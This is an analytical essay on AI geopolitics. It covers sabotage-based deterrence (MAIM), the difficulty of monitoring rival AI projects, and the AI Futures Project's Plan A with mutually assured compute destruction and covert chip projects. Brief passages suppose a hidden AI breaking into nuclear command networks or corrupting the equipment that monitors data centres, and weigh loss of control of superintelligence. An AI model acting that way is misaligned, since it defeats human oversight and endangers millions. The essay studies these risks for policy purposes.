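Even if sabotage stayed limited, it might not deter states from racing. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, argues that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

A simple calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that winning the race is worth *V* to a state, being sabotaged costs it *c* beyond the loss of its chance to win, and sabotage works with probability *s*. Racing is better than stopping as long as

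*s* < *V* / (*V* + *c*).

If *V* is 100 and *c* is 10, sabotage would have to work more than 91 per cent of the time to make stopping the better choice. A saboteur could lower that figure to 48 per cent by adding a punishment that raised *c* to 110.

Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mostly rely on denial, which strategists tend to consider more stable. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, doubts that sabotage is enough to make a rival's project fail. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier saved version, and even the Stuxnet attack on Iran probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.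 In the war games described in the essay, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, but the attacks only slowed progress. MIRI therefore expects states to turn to punishment, which carries a much greater risk of escalation.

The RAND group also doubts that either side could carry out the physical attacks. As Mazarr sums up their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think far fewer targets matter, because a frontier project depends on a few enormous data centres and a fragile supply of chips. They are probably right about AI development today, but a government that expected sabotage would have a strong reason to spread its chips over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that doing so would slow it down in the race and cost it money.

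Nuclear weapons could also be the most reliable means of sabotage. Delaney lists possible Chinese actions ranging from cyberattacks to detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States. The resulting electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics across much of the continent and set AI back by years. He thinks the United States could not intercept every missile if China fired several. If MAIM relies on this kind of attack, it becomes a threat to start a nuclear war over an AI project. The attack would also need some of the same survivable missiles as nuclear retaliation, so a state that lost its second-strike capability might lose its best means of sabotage too.

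Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't have to stop a determined state to be useful. Sabotage would show that state how seriously its rivals took the danger, and the cost of protecting its data centres would slow it down. If the state refused every request for inspections and negotiation, others would know that it wanted dominance and "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". The reply doesn't specify those steps, but the upper rungs of Hendrycks and Khoja's escalation ladder are physical attacks and wider hostilities. Against such a state, then, MAIM would give other governments time and information, but they would still have to decide whether to risk a war.

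### Recognising a bid for dominance

Saboteurs also have to know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work: a nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, the victim can see it coming, the victim knows who launched it, the victim's weapons would survive, retaliation would succeed, nuclear weapons rarely escape human control, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI sabotage fails some of these conditions and that it is unclear whether sabotage meets the others.

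Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some of the comparisons are irrelevant. Destroying a project sets its owner back whether or not the owner knows who did it, and a saboteur that attacks first doesn't need forces that can survive an attack. Those points are fair, but they also want states to use early attacks to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. If nobody admits to an attack, the rival can't learn from it whose line it crossed, and it might blame the wrong country.

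Defining the red line is a harder problem. Developers could automate AI research gradually, with no single step large enough to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that the early stages of this shift are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. There may also be no single step that brings dominance. In an example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a state at the thirtieth level of capability might dominate a rival at the fifteenth but not one only slightly behind. A lagging state therefore needs to watch the size of the gap, which is much harder to define as a red line than an activity is.

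Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, gives four reasons to expect mistakes in monitoring AI progress. Governments may watch chips and data centres and miss better algorithms, as many American officials seem to have done before China's DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. The work may be spread over many laboratories. And the spying needed to monitor the work may look like preparation for theft or attack.

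He warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, or might miss a real race because it had never heard of a new model design. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that one in 20 of a rival's large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and that an intelligence agency recognises 90 per cent of such bids but also raises the alarm over 10 per cent of harmless projects. If its government sabotaged a project after every alarm, about two-thirds of the projects it attacked would be harmless.

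Inspections would reduce these errors, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest threatening sabotage to obtain them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack when a rival crosses a line if it needs inspections to know that the line has been crossed. It could threaten something else the rival values, such as unrelated industry, but that would be blackmail, which states have good reason to resist. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. This would delay many of the benefits of AI.

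Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangerous, but say the race to superintelligence causes these dangers, not MAIM. They think states will be tempted to attack one another's projects with or without MAIM, and that clear communication would make the attacks rarer and more limited. The RAND group instead expects a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia.

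Much of this disagreement is about what governments would do if nobody promoted MAIM. Agreed signals and remote data centres should help if governments would sabotage AI projects anyway, but if they wouldn't, a doctrine of sabotage could create the danger it is supposed to manage. Mazarr reports that so far neither government seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat, and that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe the competition as gradual. This is some evidence against Hendrycks and Khoja's view of what governments would do by default, although a visible intelligence recursion could quickly change those expectations.

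### Delaney's three premises

In a December 2025 review of this debate, Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will happen into three claims and gives a rough probability for each, assuming that the United States leads China in AI.

| Claim | Probability | How surviving nuclear deterrence affects it |
|---|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely | 70% | Makes it less likely, because China could still retaliate |
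| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | Makes it less likely, because China fears escalation |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% | Makes it more likely, because the United States fears nuclear war |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. Each one assumes that the previous claims are true, so multiplying them is valid even if the claims are related. The probabilities are Delaney's personal judgments.

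The last column shows the nuclear dilemma again, and changing one probability at a time shows roughly how large it is. If China were so sure of its deterrent that the first probability fell to 30 per cent, the chance of MAIM would drop to about 11 per cent. If instead the United States were so sure it could disarm China that the third fell to 20 per cent, the chance would drop to about 8 per cent. MAIM is most likely when China doubts that its deterrent will last but the United States is still deterred by it. The timing reply describes these conditions, which may be short-lived.

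Delaney also separates predicting MAIM from recommending it. Someone could expect it to happen and still think it a bad idea, for instance because a nuclear war would be worse than American dominance. Supporters of MAIM would keep data centres remote and some secrets easy to steal, and would try to make China more worried about superintelligence. Supporters of an American race to superintelligence would instead fortify the data centres and threaten severe retaliation for any attack. Delaney finds a few steps useful either way, including research on alignment and on ways to verify an agreement.

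### Plans that protect data centres instead

Some of the newer proposals from RAND abandon the threat of sabotage. Mazarr argues that the Cold War peace held because neither side could gain from striking first, and that MAIM inverts this logic. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence on them and try to avoid falling decisively behind. They would also hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend a more resilient AI industry in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), drawing on what stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry.

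Under MAIM, Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres to stay exposed to attack, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 left cities exposed by limiting missile defences. Mazarr wants to protect data centres instead. His comparison with the Cold War is inexact because an AI data centre, unlike a missile submarine, is more than a means of retaliation. The leader in AI could also use a well-protected data centre to design weapons that would disarm its rival, and the rival would have lost its chance to intervene.

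Mazarr can accept that risk because he doubts that disarming superweapons are a serious danger. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no state gains an absolute advantage at any one moment. The political scientist Erica Lonergan goes further in an article for Perry World House, citing MAIM as an example of hype about military AI and deterrence.

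Protecting data centres is the safer policy if the sceptics are right about nuclear deterrence, because it removes a possible cause of war and leaves each side with its arsenal. If they are wrong, a lagging state would give up its ability to stop the leader and then lose its arsenal too. Mazarr's plan therefore relies more than MAIM on mutual vulnerability surviving superintelligence.

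## Agreements that assume deterrence between AI-armed states

Mazarr's plan would protect American and Chinese data centres from attack but let the two countries keep competing. AI 2040: Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would have them stop racing. Both would keep powerful AI, monitor each other's use of it, and approach superintelligence together over about ten years. The plan's main safeguard against domination is to stop either country getting far ahead. It also relies, mostly implicitly, on nuclear deterrence to keep a breakdown of the agreement from turning into a world war and to protect a country whose rival cheats.

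### The bargain

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay it until 2040. The authors put the chance of something like this at 5 to 20 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even with the deal, the risk of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 per cent.

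The deal bans intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly design their own successors. Developers must publish their research, including how they train their models, but not the model weights. This lets other companies and countries catch up. New data centres must be easy for the other side to destroy, so that the two countries would return to roughly their starting positions if the deal collapsed.

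The limit on AI capability rises at the same rate in America and China during the early 2030s. In the middle of the decade, both countries pause at AI that matches the best human experts and use it to work on making more capable systems safe. America gives up its lead in algorithms by sharing research, but keeps its lead in computing power. Kokotajlo calls the sharing a serious concession to China and thinks it is one reason China might accept the agreement.

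Neither country has to trust the other. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory and use sales records to find most of the old ones. The plan estimates that the two governments could account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres open to the other country's auditors. According to 80,000 Hours, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

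Companies would post their research logs on a public website as they did the work. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly government audits, because a company could do a lot between visits or persuade an inspector that dangerous work was harmless. A rival company would understand the logs and have good reason to complain.

### Keeping the two sides equal

Plan A uses some of the arguments that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence much more than others.

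| Argument | Its place in Plan A |
|---|---|
| A disarming strike could never be certain enough | Plays no part in Kokotajlo's case for the deal |
| Rivals with similar AI can protect themselves | Central and explicit, though applied to power in general, not to missiles |
| Armies adopt new technology slowly | Implicit at most, since the plan expects robots to transform industry within years |
| Rich countries have too much to lose | Explicit, but as a reason to keep the agreement, not to refrain from a nuclear strike |

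The agreement would preserve deterrence mainly by keeping the two countries' AI capabilities close. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that an intelligence explosion could turn a six-month gap into an enormous difference in ability, but that without one the gap is "not something that enables somebody to take over the world". If he is right, then without an intelligence explosion neither country could develop a disarming force years before the other could respond. Both would remain vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, even if the agreement didn't mention submarines or missile trucks.

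The plan also limits economic growth to one doubling a year. Alexander's reason is that if America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and America "could easily crush its rival". Washington's limited leverage over a much poorer Russia suggests that this doesn't follow if nuclear deterrence holds. Alexander's worry makes sense only if the extra wealth would buy weapons that could overcome the rival's arsenal, or if the richer country could win by pressure that never justified a nuclear response. On this point Plan A is closer to Aschenbrenner than to Fearon.

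The same is true of the reasons Kokotajlo gives for China to sign. He thinks Chinese leaders now expect time to favour them, but may later realise that America's advantage in computing power will keep the United States ahead. They would then want to avoid a period, even of six months, in which only the United States had superintelligence. If China trusted its nuclear forces, it would fear those six months less and have less reason to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres. It might still sign because it feared that someone would lose control of a superintelligence, a risk that no arsenal can deter.

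China may not expect to fall behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on LessWrong, notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and doubts that a confident, rising power would accept such an invasive agreement because of a US lead of about eight months. One of the plan's authors replied that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China did catch up. That is true, but each side would then have less reason to fear the other, and the case for signing would rest more on the danger of losing control of AI.

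### Mutually assured compute destruction

If an agreement lets both countries keep building data centres, its collapse could be very dangerous, because a race would resume with far more computing power than before. Plan A addresses this with mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), under which each side can destroy the other's new AI chips. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM. It differs from MAIM in that the two countries agree on the targets beforehand and try to ensure that nobody dies.

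The United States and China could make their AI chips vulnerable to each other in two ways. Each country's chips could require a regular coded message from the other to keep working. The countries could also build their new data centres abroad. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's rule for choosing host countries, which is to pick those "least secure against their rival's military intervention". China would build in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to take over the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips to prevent their capture. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods, since politicians may distrust a technical switch and voters may dislike building abroad.

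The coded messages work like a nuclear system that launches unless someone cancels the launch, except that a fault would cause an economic crisis rather than a nuclear war. A state could still cheat by secretly disabling the mechanism in its own chips.

The data centres abroad depend more on nuclear deterrence. Suppose Chinese troops crossed into Mongolia and seized American data centres worth trillions of dollars. The United States could not easily defend them there, but it could attack China elsewhere. Its strongest reason not to would be that China could destroy American cities. If either side could disarm the other, the mutual threat to computers would no longer be reliable, because that side could seize its rival's data centres and threaten much worse if its own were attacked. Kokotajlo doesn't make this argument himself, but he says he wants MACD to be "an off-ramp from World War III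 rather than an on-ramp" and accepts that it could still lead to such a war.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Tom Davidson makes the most detailed criticism of MACD in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under nuclear deterrence, America doesn't attack Russia because Russia would hit back. By the same logic, he argues, America would not destroy China's data centres if China cheated, because China would then destroy America's.

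He adds that destroying data centres would not be enough, because a country could soon replace the chips if it still had its chip factories, and the factories if it still had its robots. Punishing a breach would therefore mean destroying most of the physical economy on both sides. He thinks the political pressure against this would be immense.

Kokotajlo argues that each prosperous year gives both countries more reason to keep the deal, but prosperity also gives them more reason to overlook a breach. Suppose that a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 units of value, and that destroying both sides' computers would remove the danger but lose 20. Destruction is then worthwhile if ignoring the breach carries more than a 2 per cent chance of disaster. If ten more years of growth raised the loss from destruction to 80, the chance would have to be above 8 per cent.

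Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wants destruction to have serious enough consequences that nobody threatens it over a tariff. Governments would use diplomacy against a project that worried them and destruction only against one that terrified them. He concedes that a future American president, encouraged by real progress in safety, might start an intelligence explosion, betting that other countries wouldn't carry out their threats. He thinks this would still be better than today's race, because other countries would hold back only if they thought the danger was modest. That reply is fair if those countries judge the danger correctly, but Kokotajlo's greatest worry is that regulators will misjudge it.

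They might also have very little time to judge it. Davidson calculates from the plan's figures that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Davidson suggests that AI systems might have to order the destruction without human approval. Like automatic nuclear retaliation, this would make the threat more believable but could lead to destruction over a false alarm.

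False alarms are a serious problem for MACD because cheating is hard to recognise. *Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that radar can show both nuclear powers whether missiles are in the air, whereas a dangerous AI project might be visible only to experts who disagree. The essay also criticises Plan A for offering no way to settle disputes short of destruction. In one episode, a Chinese company develops AI that keeps learning on the job, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The essay asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The author who replied was willing to consider a better procedure, but thought that openness and MACD would improve on the present even without one.

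Either side might also trigger MACD for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on advanced chips than America's did, destroying everyone's chips could leave China relatively stronger. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that exposed data centres, unlike some nuclear forces, might not survive an attack. The data centres' owner may therefore feel pressure to use them before losing them, and an enemy may be tempted to strike during a false alarm.

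Triggering MACD would also widen America's lead over China in computing power. By Davidson's account, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20 per cent. Each would also keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If only those chips survived, America's advantage would rise from less than two to one to ten to one. China would still have the published algorithms, but it would lose its near-equality in AI when relations were at their worst. If that near-equality had kept its missiles safe, triggering MACD would endanger them, which is another reason to doubt that China would do it.

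Davidson would rather freeze the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly, so that less stored-up computing power would become available if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers Plan A's approach, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and safer kinds of AI may need much more computing power. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so many data centres is a good idea only if covert projects are a serious concern and both verification and MACD are reliable.

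### A hidden project gets ahead

China could sign the agreement and secretly keep some of its chips. In the scenario, smuggled chips run beneath a hydroelectric power station, which supplies their electricity. An analysis by the scenario's team, quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a well-run Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving America unambiguous evidence. The team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

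Such a small project would normally fall far behind. But the official projects pause in the mid-2030s, so it would only have to keep improving until it passed the level where they stopped. It could read all their published research, including methods the two governments had banned. According to Alexander, the plan calculates that the project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan doesn't call for a slowdown much longer than that.

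If the estimate is wrong, the hidden project could build a superintelligence in 2036 before American intelligence finds it. If that project has 1.5 per cent of the original stock of chips, the official projects have at least 66 times as many. The plan's rule is that ten times the computing power gives five times the speed. At that rate, the official projects could do ten years of the hidden project's work in about six months, or in about eight days with the hundredfold growth expected by 2033. The rule can't be trusted that far, but it supports Kokotajlo's point that if a tiny project can reach superintelligence in a couple of years, the large ones can do it much sooner.

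The stored computing power that Davidson fears would also let the victim of cheating catch up, but only by rushing to superintelligence in days, with a high risk of losing control. Nuclear deterrence could matter most here, because a government that expected its missiles to survive for another year or two would not have to take that risk. It could expose the project, demand inspections, attack the power station, or start protecting its missiles.

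How long the defender could wait depends on what the hidden AI still had to build. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 36 months to turn advanced AI into a disarming force. The table shows the latest month the defender could discover the project and still finish a countermeasure in time. The 30 months in the middle row is an illustrative figure for a defender that uses only its expert-level AI instead of rushing to match the attacker's.

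| Countermeasure | Latest safe discovery at normal building speeds | If both sides build ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy drones designed with equally good AI, 18 months | Month 18 | Month 1.8 |
| Decoy drones designed with weaker AI, 30 months | Month 6 | Month 0.6 |
| Mesh, fabric covers and simple decoys for missile trucks, 4 months | Month 32 | Month 3.2 |

Plan A's industrial boom makes the right-hand column more relevant, which is bad for the defender. But the agreement also makes a secret military build-up harder. It would confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that other countries monitor, and a computer hidden under a dam would have no factories. To build thousands of interceptors or underwater sensors, China would have to divert robots from those zones or assemble an industry elsewhere. Either should alert the United States, probably well before the force was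 ready.

The hidden AI would be more dangerous if it could do harm without new hardware, for instance by breaking into nuclear command networks or corrupting the equipment that monitors the data centres. Submarines at sea with standing orders would then be America's best protection.

The AI Futures Project puts the hidden project's chance of victory at "less than 10%" in this scenario. To win, the hidden project must stay undetected and progress fast enough, according to the passage a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project blog. Neither condition involves America's nuclear weapons, so the AI Futures Project seems to count a sufficient AI lead as victory in itself, an assumption that sceptics of a disarming strike reject. If a project that met both conditions still had only an even chance of overcoming the American arsenal, a 10 per cent chance of victory would fall to 5 per cent.

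The paper concludes that cheating wouldn't be worth trying, but that depends on what happens to a country that is caught. With victory worth 100 and peace worth 50, as before, a 10 per cent chance of victory is tempting if failing leaves the country no worse off, but the prospect of losing about 6 if it failed would deter it. If abundance had raised the value of peace to 95, a loss of less than 1 would be enough. Tariffs or exclusion from some of the benefits of AI might impose such a loss, so the agreement could deter this kind of cheating even if nobody believed the threat to destroy the data centres.

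The reader who quoted the estimate objected that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States down. But China would get the same benefit if it complied, so the slowdown better explains why it might sign than why it would cheat. A government that thought its rival was cheating would still have a reason to cheat. In three or four of the roughly 100 war games that Kokotajlo's team has run, the world shut down most of its AI while the United States, China or both secretly continued a small project.

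### If governments trust their deterrents

If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would probably survive AGI, fear of being conquered is a poor reason to race in a panic or to attack a rival first. A government that accepted his view could be more patient than Plan A assumes. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same. One of his tentative ideas is to require these companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training. He guesses this would slow AI progress by 25 to 50 per cent, and thinks it would slow China as well, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones.

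If he is wrong about China, the United States might lose its lead. That would be much less alarming if its submarines were safe, although it could still lose influence over allies such as Taiwan. If deterrence survives, a slowdown is therefore easier for the leading country to accept, but the country behind has less reason to demand one.

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy draw a more cautious lesson. In Rodriguez's summary, their reassurance applies only to states that keep a secure second-strike capability, so governments have to make sure they keep one. Lalwani advises bringing AI and nuclear experts together and searching nuclear systems for weaknesses now, which would be useful with or without an agreement. Under Plan A, each country would also have years of access to expert-level AI, and the pause would be far safer if countries used that AI to test their own submarines and command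 networks.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, from RAND, would make the AI industry more resilient. This is almost the opposite of Plan A, which deliberately makes new data centres easy to destroy. Friedman's objection to exposed data centres is a good argument for AGI Rideout in a crisis. But like Mazarr's plan, AGI Rideout suits only a government confident that its nuclear forces will last.

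Building data centres in exposed places also requires a willing host. Mowshowitz's round-up quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they are put there because America could easily seize them. Kokotajlo answers that another country could take Canada's place, and that somewhere like Mongolia might welcome the money and influence. The host would also be able to destroy the data centres itself, which both superpowers would have to accept.

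### Handing over the missiles

Plan A eventually gives AI systems control of nuclear weapons. Alexander says that once people are very certain that AI systems share their values, around 2040 in the scenario, governments would give those systems the final say over a few critical powers. Politicians would still make everyday policy. If someone staged a coup and tried to launch the missiles for no reason, Alexander says, "an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and it says no".

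An AI that refused every unjustified launch would be a strong safeguard against a disarming strike, provided the other side trusted it. It is less clear whether it would retaliate after an attack, when killing millions more people could no longer save anyone. If a rival expected it not to, the deterrent would be gone. This would matter a great deal unless both countries' missiles were controlled by AI systems that would never strike first. The two governments would therefore have to hand over their missiles together, and each would need a way to check that the other's AI would behave as its makers claimed.
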